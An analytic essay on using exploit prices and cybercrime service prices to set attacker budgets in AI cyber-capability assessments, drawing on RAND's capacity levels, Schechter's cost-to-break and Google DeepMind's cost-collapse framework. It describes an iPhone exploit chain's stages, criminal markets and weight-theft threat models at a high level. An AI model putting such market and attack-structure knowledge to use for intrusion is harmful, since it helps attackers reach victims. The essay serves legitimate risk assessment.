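# Exploit prices and cybercrime service prices as measures of what an attacker's budget buys

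## What is for sale, and how a price becomes a budget assumption

Exploit prices and cybercrime service prices are what people charge for the means of breaking into computer systems, or for doing the break-in themselves. Some of these prices are public. Firms that supply governments advertise rewards for hacking tools, criminals post rates on online forums, and court cases and leaks occasionally reveal what a buyer actually paid. These prices are useful for assessing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). An AI model that can write a hacking tool gives little help to an attacker who could already have bought the same tool, but may greatly help one who could not. A price anchor, an observed market price used as the reference point for what an attacker can afford, helps to tell these attackers apart.

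### From a flaw to stolen data

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that could let someone break its security. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, or an exploit for one. Once the maker discloses or patches the flaw, the zero-day becomes an n-day, which still works on systems whose owners have not installed the update. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), an international declaration on the trade in intrusion tools, gives similar working definitions.

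An iPhone exploit kit named Coruna shows the whole sequence from flaw to theft. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), one of the kit's 23 exploits starts from a flaw in WebKit, the engine behind the iPhone's browser. It lets a web page run the attacker's instructions inside the browser, but does not by itself give the attacker control of the phone. For a phone running iOS 17.2, Google's inventory lists further exploits that defeat a hardware check against tampering, gain higher privileges, and get around another layer of memory protection. Exploits combined to get past successive defenses form an exploit chain. This chain gives the attacker access through a hidden program that runs with the highest privileges and fetches extra modules on command. In the campaign where Google recovered the full kit, that program and its modules searched the phone for bank details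 and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

Most flaws never get that far. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that an input which crashes a program may give an attacker nothing to build on, and that an exploit which works on a test machine may fail against a hardened target. Their formula for this attrition describes defenders who use AI to find flaws, but the same arithmetic applies to attackers. It divides the total cost of generating suspected flaws, checking them and establishing that they matter by *N* × *s* × *e*, where *N* is the number of suspected flaws, *s* the share that are genuine vulnerabilities, and *e* the share of those that someone could exploit. If, for illustration, there are 1,000 suspected flaws and a tenth pass each filter, the cost of all 1,000 is spread over ten exploitable vulnerabilities, none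 of which is yet a chain.

*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) treats the defect, the exploit, the chain and the access as four separate objects of sale, each with its own buyers. Software makers pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a defect so that the company can fix it. Brokers and firms that assemble chains buy single exploits, and governments buy finished chains. Intelligence services pay for access to a target's communications. Ransomware gangs also pay for access, and according to Ellis they don't care whether they get in with a stolen password, an n-day or a zero-day. The stolen data is then sold on criminal forums, which Europol's *Organised Crime Online* (2025) describes.

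A researcher who has just found a vulnerability may sell it for defense, for attack, or without knowing which, and has an incentive to sell it more than once, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute that held a workshop with people from the field. The defensive and offensive markets overlap less as developers turn the flaw into a full intrusion tool, which costs far more than a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. One participant said that no one sells a proof of concept to a law enforcement agency.

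A bounty for an iPhone flaw and a broker's price for an iPhone exploit chain are prices for different things, and quoting both as "the price of an iPhone bug" confuses them. A product's price also depends on more than the labor that went into it. Pesoli and colleagues list the other influences as usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and the available substitutes.

### Exploit brokers, criminal services and hired intruders

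Exploit brokers are firms that buy zero-day exploits from researchers and resell them, usually to governments. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told Lawfare that a researcher who knows no government customer will probably want such a middleman, and that middlemen also sell to each other, with markups. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), which draws on interviews with brokers and researchers, describes a trade that relies on reputation and word of mouth. Brokers often sell a single component, while resellers bundle exploits with spyware, training and technical support. British intelligence estimates that about 100 states have acquired commercial intrusion tools, according to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*.

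Criminal services let people rent skills or tools they lack. An initial access broker breaks into organizations and sells the access to others. In ransomware-as-a-service, one group supplies the infrastructure and the ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), and affiliates carry out the attacks under an agreement on fees or a split of the ransom. Sellers also use other criminal services. Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025) describes brokers of stolen passwords who rent infostealers (programs that harvest login details) and use networks of hijacked computers to run their phishing and spam campaigns. The price of a stolen login therefore already includes the prices of other services, and an analyst who adds those prices separately counts the same expense twice.

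Hack-for-hire is intrusion that a freelancer or a company carries out for a paying client. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another US think tank, separates these tailored jobs from off-the-shelf hacking products and from exploits. The client names a target and receives the results without having to use any hacking tools. In the Pall Mall definitions, some companies supply the capability and often the infrastructure, while the customer picks the targets. Unaffiliated hackers bring their own tools and sometimes choose the targets themselves. States hire both, and Chatham House lists private investigators and firms engaged in corporate espionage among the frequent users of illicit intrusion. Sellers in this market charge for the result. A US indictment of March 2025 over the Chinese contractor i-Soon, which Ellis cites, documents fees per compromised email account.

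Exploits do move from one market to another. Peter Williams, a former employee of the US defense contractor L3Harris's subsidiary Trenchant, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling at least eight of the company's exploits to a Russian broker, probably Operation Zero, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). The Coruna exploit kit spread further. Google first saw parts of it in February 2025, when a surveillance vendor's customer was using it. A suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians that summer, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial websites. Apple had patched the WebKit flaw in January 2024, so it was already an n-day when each of them used it. Google says it is unclear how the kit passed between these users, but sees the case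 as a sign of an active market in second-hand exploits. It gives no price for any of the transfers, which is a problem for anyone who relies on prices, because a budget too small to buy the kit new may have been enough later.

### Why a capability assessment needs an attacker

A capability assessment examines whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, which depends on who the attacker is. A model that can adapt a known exploit to a new target may greatly improve a lone amateur's chances but save an intelligence agency only a few hours. Assessors use the term "uplift" for the improvement AI gives an attacker over what the attacker could do without it. To measure uplift, they need a description of the attacker without AI, called an actor profile. It states the attacker's assumed skill, staff, time and money, and assessors use it to set how hard a test should be.

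An attacker's budget determines which tools it can buy, beyond those its skill and staff let it make, and so which tools it has without AI. Suppose a model passes a test by producing a tool that criminals already rent out. If the budget in the attacker's profile covers the rent, the model has saved the attacker some money and perhaps some trouble. If it doesn't, the model has given the attacker a new tool. An assessor who sets the budget too low will therefore credit the model with tools the attacker could already have bought or rented. An assessor who sets it too high will miss real uplift by assuming purchases the attacker could never have afforded.

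### RAND's five operational capacity levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US research organization RAND, sorts attacks into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, with figures for staff, time and money. It uses them to work out how well AI developers must guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, against theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions with the same amounts and applies them to the theft of research know-how.

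| Level and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Already in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
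| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

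The levels describe operations, so one group can appear at more than one level. A capable gang counts as OC2 when it makes an untargeted or low-priority attempt, and as OC3 when it commits ten people for months. OC3 also includes insiders, such as disgruntled employees, who have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but start from inside the organization. RAND groups them with the syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

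The budget in each definition covers "the specific operation" and comes on top of whatever the attacker already has. From OC2 upward, the dollar figure therefore understates the attacker's means, and RAND warns that for well-equipped states one more attack costs much less than building the capability did. The definitions also don't specify whether the budget includes the team's pay, which matters greatly at OC4. Ten million dollars across 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which ordinary salaries for specialists could use up entirely. If the state pays the salaries separately, the full $10 million is available for purchases.

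RAND says little about how it chose the dollar ceilings. It interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, information security specialists and staff of AI companies, and in its methods chapter it says that the team developed the categories "in consultation with experts" and describes them as thresholds along a continuum. In the chapter defining the levels, RAND adds that they compress funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into a single scale, and it invites readers to adjust them where their own threats differ. Neither chapter derives the ceilings from market prices or the cost of known attacks. The ceilings are all powers of ten, each ten or a hundred times the last, and appear to be orders of magnitude that experts found reasonable. They are good enough for roughly sorting attackers, but a conclusion shouldn't depend on whether a tool costs $900,000 or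 $1.1 million.

### The anchoring procedure

An assessor who has a profile and some prices can make the comparison in six steps. The example is the theft of a company's customer records, and the sums are invented.

1. Choose an attack. It has to be specific about the target and about what counts as success, because "hacking a company" has no price. Here the attacker must get into a mid-sized firm's network and come out with the customer database.

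2. List the components. The thief needs a way in, tools for moving through the network, servers to receive the data and someone's time to run it all. Most components have substitutes, and the list should include them. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, by abusing login credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%. An assessor who writes down "one zero-day" as the way in will usually have priced the wrong attack.

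3. Price each component, and record what sort of price it is. An offer price is what a buyer advertises it will pay, often as a maximum. An asking price is what a seller demands in a listing. A transaction price is what someone paid, as a court record, contract, invoice or official disclosure shows. For labor the price is hours multiplied by a wage, unless the assessor has decided that the attackers' own time is free.

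4. Add the prices up along the cheapest route that would really work. Say that purchased access, rented tools, servers and a specialist's time come to $40,000.

5. Compare the total with the profile's budget. At $40,000 the theft is out of reach for OC2, with its ceiling of $10,000, and well within reach for OC3. Staff and time have to fit as well: a plan that needs four people is no use to an OC2 attacker, however cheap it is. Where everything fits, the assessor treats the attack as something the attacker can do already.

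6. Ask what AI changes. The assessor goes back to the list, replaces the components that a model can supply with the cost of having the model supply them, failed attempts and human checking included, and adds up again. If the new total is $8,000, the theft has come within an OC2 attacker's budget. An OC3 group could afford it before and now saves $32,000 per attempt, which may still matter a good deal if the group spends the savings on further victims. If the total falls only to $30,000, the OC2 attacker is still shut out.

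The recalculation compares a market price with a production cost, and one can change without the other. A seller whose costs have dropped can keep charging the old price as long as buyers have no alternative. An attacker with the skill to turn the model's output into a working attack can run the model directly and pay the new cost immediately.

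## The case for judging AI against what attackers can already buy

The anchoring procedure is based on the claim that an AI model adds little when it supplies what attackers can already buy cheaply, and a lot when it supplies what they couldn't afford before. There are good arguments for that claim.

Two models can get the same score on a hacking test even though one does work that any criminal can rent by the month and the other does work that only a few governments could previously pay for. The market price of the work distinguishes the two cases. A seller has to recover the cost of the hours, the failed attempts and the risk of arrest, while a buyer won't pay more than the next cheapest way of getting the same result. An assessor can therefore use the price to learn something about how hard the work is and what substitutes exist, without doing the work.

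Measuring by price also accounts for attackers who buy the skills they lack. A test that compares amateurs with and without a model omits this option, because outside the laboratory those without a model could rent a finished phishing site, for example.

When developers refuse cyber requests or limit who has access, they also hinder defenders, who need to find the same flaws as attackers. Blocking help that criminals can buy elsewhere for a few dollars burdens defenders with almost no effect on criminals. Developers would do better to concentrate restrictions on work that is still expensive to buy.

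### Schechter's cost to break

The idea of measuring security by the price of defeating it comes from security economics. Software customers couldn't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so companies had little reason to spend money on security. To address this, Stuart Schechter proposed a number that customers could compare in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002). He called it the cost to break, and defined it as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in the system.

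Schechter took the idea from cryptographers, who estimate what an adversary would have to spend to break a cipher with the cheapest equipment and the best known techniques. A system that no one can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. In a footnote, he added the condition that the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

Nobody can look this cost up, so Schechter proposed using rewards to estimate it. To get an upper limit, a company offers a reward for a working exploit against a competitor's product. If a tester takes the money, a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same amount, so the cost to break is no higher than the reward. To get a lower limit for its own product, the company offers a reward for every new vulnerability and fixes each one until the reports stop. By then, anyone who could find another for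 less than the reward would have reported it, so the cost to break is at least the reward.

A company that starts with a generous reward may overpay for many flaws. Schechter proposed starting low and raising the reward over time. The tester who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait long for a higher reward, because the tester with the next lowest cost would claim it first.

Schechter's 2004 doctoral thesis named the idea the "market price of vulnerability", according to Financial Cryptography's blog post *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006). The post appeared after Russian hackers had sold an exploit for a flaw in Windows Metafile, an image format, to any buyer for $4,000. By Schechter's reasoning, the sale capped the cost of breaking into a Windows computer at $4,000 while the flaw remained unpatched.

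Schechter compared two products that faced the same attackers. An assessor of AI keeps the product and the attackers the same, and compares the cost to break the product before and after the attackers get the model. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), a summary that Schechter co-wrote, states that the risk to a system also depends on the number of potential adversaries. That number can rise when the cost to break falls, because more people can afford the attack.

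### The rule and an invented example

Let *B* be the attacker's budget, *P* the price of the cheapest existing route to a given result, and *C* the full cost of getting the same result with AI. There are four possibilities.

- If *C* ≤ *B* < *P*, the attack is newly affordable.
- If *C* < *P* ≤ *B*, the attacker could already afford the attack and can now do more of it.
- If *C* ≥ *P*, AI adds nothing on price.
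- If *B* < *C* < *P*, AI has made the attack cheaper, but it still costs more than the attacker has.

An attacker who can use either route picks the cheaper one. A budget of *B* therefore buys *B*/*P* attempts without AI and *B*/min(*P*, *C*) with it, rounded down to whole numbers.

Schechter's word "expected" matters for *C* because failed runs also cost money. If one run costs *r* and a share *s* of runs succeed, each success costs *r*/*s* on average. For example, if a run costs $150 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $1,500. Adding $500 for a specialist's time to check the output brings *C* to $2,000.

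Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the result is access to one company's network. The cheapest existing route is an exploit that costs $160,000 and works only against that company, so *P* is $160,000. *C* is $2,000. The budgets in the table are the ceilings for RAND's OC2 and OC3 operations. In the last column, a criminal is also selling stolen credentials that give the same access for $500.

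| Budget | Attempts without AI | Attempts with AI | Attempts with stolen credentials, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| $1 million | 6 | 500 | 2,000 |

With the credentials on sale, *P* is $500, which is less than *C*, so AI offers no price advantage. The attacker with $10,000 could already make 20 attempts without it. The model looks alarming only if we mistake the price of the exploit for the price of access. Using the exploit price, it gives the OC2 attacker an attack that was sixteen times too expensive and lets the OC3 group make about eighty times as many attempts.

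The credentials are a fair comparison only where they give the same access. If a company requires a physical security key for every login, a stolen password may be useless, and *P* for that target goes back up to $160,000. If *C* later fell to $100, AI would be cheaper than the credentials, and the OC2 attacker could make 100 attempts instead of 20.

Schechter's footnote about repeated thefts complicates the example further. Suppose the $160,000 exploit works against 100 companies, while the AI route still costs $2,000 per company. An OC3 group that buys the exploit pays $1,600 per company and has no reason to use the model. The OC2 attacker can't raise $160,000 up front, however low the cost per company, so AI still makes an attack possible for it. For a reusable tool, an assessor needs the purchase price to judge who can attack at all, and the price per target to judge how often they can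 attack.

All of this treats money as the attacker's constraint, which critics of the method dispute.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops a related argument in detail in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The paper criticises existing tests because defenders don't learn what to do differently from an AI's high score for reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. It argues that assessors should ask how AI changes the cost of an attack.

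Their "cost collapse" argument is that some stages of an attack have always needed so much time, money or expertise that only well-resourced groups could manage them. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could drastically reduce the resources those stages need. They distinguish capability uplift, which lets more attackers mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. These correspond roughly to the first two cases of the rule.

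Rodriguez and colleagues propose a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks whose costs assessors would track as models improve, much as a statistics office measures inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods. They examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, Google's data on real breaches and a public database of major incidents. They then chose types of attack that are common, do serious damage and could benefit from AI. The basket contains phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a site with traffic), interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and zero-day attacks.

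The next step is to find the bottlenecks, the phases that are hardest for the attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues divide an attack into seven phases, starting with reconnaissance (scouting the target) and weaponization (preparing the malicious code) and ending with the theft or sabotage itself. They drew up a first list of bottlenecks from records of past breaches. Then they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen major attacks since 2010, including the ransomware WannaCry and the espionage campaign against customers of the software company SolarWinds. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat it without AI tools, and the direct expenses. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a $500,000 salary, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's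 total resources.

Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. On average, it took 36% of the resources and cost $206,700, or about five months of one specialist's pay. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven, and on average it took 19% of the resources and cost $44,800. These costs depend heavily on the assumed salary. If weaponization were all labor, it would cost about $41,000 at a salary of $100,000. Single cases can also distort the averages. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

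The percentages are more useful, because they limit how far the total cost can fall when AI takes over only part of the work. If a model did all the weaponization for free, an attack with the average division of costs would still cost 64% of what it did before. If reconnaissance were free too, it would cost 45%. A hypothetical $300,000 attack would then cost about $135,000, far more than an attacker with $10,000 can afford. Costs will collapse only if AI makes most of the phases cheap or the attacker can buy the remaining ones cheaply from someone else.

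Once assessors know which phases are bottlenecks, they design tests for them. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how long a model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. Assessors would then combine the results into a "cost differential score". A higher score means the model could do more to disrupt the economics of attack.

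Rodriguez and colleagues don't publish such a score for any model. They report how often Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, succeeded in capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. It solved 11 of 50, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection (40%) and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities (6.25%). A chart shows the phases in which AI might reduce costs, but gives no amounts. They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but this finding is now only of historical interest.

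The framework's only dollar figures are therefore the surveyed experts' estimates of labor and direct expenses. Rodriguez and colleagues give no market prices for exploits or criminal services, and they don't report what it cost to run Gemini. The survey provides a rough ceiling for *P* in the rule, since an attacker who could buy a tool for less than the cost of making it presumably would, but there are no figures for *C* or *B*.

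The missing budget would be a problem even if the score had been published. Cost falls by nearly 99% whether it goes from $160,000 to $2,000 or from $400 to $5. The first fall brings an attack within an OC2 budget, while the second lowers the cost of an attack that an OC1 amateur with $1,000 could already afford. If the score records only the percentage, an assessor can't tell which has happened.

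*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses the similar concept of marginal risk, meaning threats that AI introduces or amplifies "beyond traditional attack methods". It grades each step of an attack by how far the use of AI has spread, from no demonstrated effect, through research papers and early real cases, to large-scale use. A step can get the top grade even if it was already cheap before AI. The grades are therefore a good guide to where attackers use AI, but they don't show how much attackers gain from it.

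### What the developers' thresholds compare a model with

AI developers publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes during development. These thresholds would be the natural place to compare a model with what attackers can already buy.

OpenAI sets cyber thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Google's equivalent is its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research but none specific to cyberattacks, so the table covers only OpenAI and Google.

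| Threshold | What the model does | Baseline of existing tools | Cost | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develops working zero-days of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | None | None | None |
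| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods | Publicly available resources | None | None |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Removes the same bottlenecks as at High, with substantial uplift | None | None | "Small organizations" |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | As at Critical | None | None | None |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | None | None |

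None of these thresholds includes what an attack costs or what the attacker can spend. OpenAI's dollar figures measure damage: hundreds of billions of dollars for "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework, and $1 billion from a single incident in the legal document.

OpenAI comes closest to the price rule earlier in the Preparedness Framework, where it explains how it decides which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could not cause it without advanced AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". This is almost the same as comparing *B*, *P* and *C*. But OpenAI applies the criterion to whole areas of risk and doesn't repeat the comparison in its cybersecurity thresholds for individual models.

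The omission probably makes little difference at the Critical level. Very few attackers could buy working zero-days in many hardened critical systems, so a model that produces them unaided would pass almost any price test as well. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The omission matters more at the High level, which a model can also reach by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The wording doesn't exclude vulnerabilities for which criminals already sell cheap exploits.

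Tier 2 does name a type of attacker, "small organizations," but OpenAI doesn't say how many people or how much money they have. A gang of ten with $1 million and a group of three with $10,000 between them would both fit the description, though the gang could buy far more on the market.

Google uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for all its misuse thresholds, according to a footnote. That world still has exploit brokers and ransomware services, so a strict reading would require Google to count what attackers could buy from them. The cyber threshold doesn't specify which attackers it means, but the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifies "low to medium resourced actors". Google argues there that such actors are unlikely to threaten its model weights in the way a group at RAND's OC3 level could.

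Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons specifies a budget, a dated baseline and the scarce expertise that a model would replace. It concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programs. A model crosses the threshold if it lets the team do something that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A cyber threshold could take the same form, with an exploit chain or a hired intruder in place of the specialist, and at least some prices are available for those.

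These documents already compare costs when they set thresholds for automated research. Anthropic counts its own research as automated if models can replace all its researchers and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Google requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" for its version of that threshold. Both companies have apparently accepted that a model's capability matters less if using it is prohibitively expensive, but they haven't applied the idea to cyberattacks.

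A threshold based on prices would also need to specify which date's prices it uses. When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it may take other companies' public models into account, and it considers the added risk likely to be low if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards. That is reasonable for a single release but can mislead over a series. If stolen credentials are left out, the attacker with $10,000 in the earlier example can't make any attempts, because the exploit costs $160,000. If a rival's model already provides the access for $2,500, then *P* is $2,500, and a new model that does it for $2,000 takes the attacker from four attempts to five. Measured against a world without generative AI, the same model takes the attacker from none to five. If every developer uses the latest prices as its baseline, each can truthfully report a small addition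 while the attacker goes from being unable to attack to attacking regularly.

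## The case that prices misjudge the attacker and the harm

The price rule from the previous section assumes that an attacker would have to pay the market price of an attack. RAND disputes this because well-equipped attackers already own much of what they need. The rule also assumes that a newly affordable attack is a sign of danger. Risk modelers dispute this because the harm from an attack also depends on how many people attempt it, how often they succeed and what each success does to the victim.

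### Attackers who already own their tools

RAND raises the first objection in its study of how attackers might steal an AI model's weights. It considers the estimated cost of an attack a poor guide to what states can do, though analysts often use such estimates to judge whether an attack is feasible. RAND's example is an analyst who estimates that buying or developing an exploit that runs an attacker's code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000. States' hacking units routinely develop such exploits, maintain them and reuse them many times. Once they have paid for tools, staff and infrastructure, they pay only the marginal cost of each further attack.

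If each operation with the $500,000 exploit also takes $5,000 (an invented figure) of operators' time and server rental, the average cost over *n* operations is $500,000/*n* + $5,000. A single operation costs $505,000, and twenty cost $30,000 each. Once the state has the exploit, each additional operation costs $5,000.

That $5,000 is too low if the state risks losing the exploit by using it. A victim may notice the attack and report the flaw, which the browser's maker will then patch. If each operation carries a 5% risk of this and the state would replace the exploit, the expected replacement cost is 5% of $500,000, or $25,000. That brings the expected cost of the next operation to $30,000. This weakens RAND's argument a little, but $30,000 is still about a seventeenth of what the analyst would have assumed.

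This error also affects estimates of what AI adds. Suppose a model can produce an equivalent exploit for $50,000. For the state in the example, the expected replacement cost falls from $25,000 to $2,500, so the model saves $22,500 per operation. An assessor who goes by the market price would put the saving at $450,000. If the maker was going to patch the flaw on the same date whether or not anyone used it, the model saves nothing on the next operation.

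But the $450,000 saving per exploit matters to a state building a stock of them. At $50,000 each, it could hold ten for the old price of one and use them less cautiously. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights includes direct access to zero-days at scale separately from finding and exploiting individual ones. An assessor of state attackers should therefore ask how a model would change the size of the stock, which the cost of a single attack doesn't show.

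Exploit prices are also small compared with what states spend on cyber operations. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on them, or about $400 million to $800 million. A $500,000 exploit would take about 0.125% of the lower figure. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. Specialists' time and the risk of discovery probably limit states more than the price of an exploit does.

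RAND instead asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely an operation at each of its five capacity levels would be to succeed with each attack method. The score covers whether the weakness exists in the target, whether the attacker can exploit it with the infrastructure it has, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. Eight of the methods scored 1 for the three lower levels and more than 1 for at least one of the two highest, OC4 and OC5. The scores can also cover methods that have no published price, such as getting an agent hired by the target. But the experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels, so their judgment is least certain for the attackers that prices also describe worst.

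### What a price contains besides effort

Pesoli and colleagues offer a further reason to separate price from cost. The five influences on price that they list, mentioned earlier, work as follows:

- **Usefulness to the buyer.** An intelligence agency may pay a great deal for access to one official's phone, while a thief looking for bank logins has no use for it.
- **Scarcity.** Prices rise when software makers harden a product and fewer people can break it. They can fall when many sellers offer the same kind of exploit.
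- **Exclusivity and operational demands.** A buyer may pay extra to be the only user, because other users could expose the flaw. Stealth, reliability and delivery at the right moment also add to the price.
- **Legal and disclosure risk.** The sale may be a crime, or someone may reveal the flaw before the buyer has used it.
- **Substitutes.** A buyer has little reason to pay more for an exploit than for another reliable way of reaching the same goal.

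Pesoli and colleagues write price as a mathematical function but give it no specific form or weights, so nobody can use it to calculate a price. It is meant to show what an analyst leaves out by reading a price as a measure of work. Production cost still matters because it limits how much sellers will supply, but Pesoli and colleagues argue that it doesn't determine the price by itself.

An exploit's price can be higher or lower than the cost of the labor that went into it. Suppose an exploit took $100,000 of labor and sells for $500,000 because a government wants it exclusively (these sums are also invented). An attacker with capable researchers could develop it for closer to $100,000. After a patch comes out, the same exploit may sell for very little, even though it took just as much work to make. Prices can also change while the work required stays the same. If a war makes governments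 bid more for phone exploits, a model that writes them will seem to save attackers more than it did the month before, even if the model hasn't changed.

This weakens the previous section's argument that an assessor can use a price as evidence of how hard the work is. It is still some evidence, but the price of an exclusive exploit for a famous target may depend more on the buyers than on the difficulty.

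Substitutes for exploits cause the most trouble in practice. Pesoli and colleagues consider an attacker trying to compromise a package registry, a site where programmers download shared code. The attacker could develop a zero-day against the registry's servers, but it might be cheaper and more reliable to buy stolen credentials, recruit an insider, trick one of the code's maintainers, or set up a fake company. An assessor who sees few zero-days in breach reports can conclude that many attackers had a cheaper way in, but not that zero-days are useless. Those reports also miss many of the attacks in which expensive exploits are most likely to appear.

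### Attackers who have to buy

Defenders of price anchors can accept all of this and still use them for attackers who have to buy what they need, because RAND's objection is about advanced, persistent attackers, especially states. Someone with $10,000 can't afford a $500,000 exploit, whether the price comes from months of labor or from a government's wish to be the only user.

Taken literally, though, the reply applies to few attackers. Among RAND's levels, only the OC1 amateur starts with nothing, and that amateur's $1,000 budget doesn't buy much.

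A better version is to price only the components the attacker lacks. This works where assessors know roughly what the attacker owns, as they often do for criminal groups whose records have leaked or come out in court. It works badly for states. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Prices are also better evidence that an attacker can get a tool than that it can't. An attacker whose budget covers the price can already get the tool if someone is willing to sell it, but one whose budget falls short may still own the tool or be able to build it. Showing that AI has made an attack newly affordable therefore requires checking the attacker's skills and existing tools as well as the price.

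The marginal-cost objection is right about states, so an assessor of OC4 or OC5 attackers should not rely on purchase prices. For most criminals, the objection is a reason to adjust the figures.

### From the cost of one attack to a year's harm

Even a correct price covers only one attack and doesn't measure how many people would attempt it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists some safety thresholds that refer to cost or time, unlike the current OpenAI and Google thresholds. Magic, an AI developer, set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a threshold of a more than twofold increase in an operator's productivity on key tasks, but the company later dropped that threshold. A tenfold reduction like the one Magic chose could apply to an attack that nobody wants to carry out, or to one that thousands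 of people are already attempting.

Risk modelers start from the harm instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies Factor Analysis of Information Risk as the best-developed earlier scheme for cyber risk. The scheme breaks risk down into how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. Its designers assumed human attackers with fairly stable abilities, so it cannot trace how a particular AI capability makes a particular attack possible.

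Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to supply that link. Their model, developed at the research organization SaferAI, calculates the expected economic damage from one type of attack in a year:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Because the four factors multiply, moderate increases in each produce a large increase in harm. If AI raised each factor by half, harm would be about five times as high.

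They apply the formula to nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a leading state that steals missile designs. Two cover ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and two cover sabotage of small and large electricity suppliers. For each scenario, they first estimate a baseline, which is the harm when attackers get no significant help from AI. The figures come from threat intelligence, government agencies, police, security vendors and past cases, and one expert reviewed each baseline.

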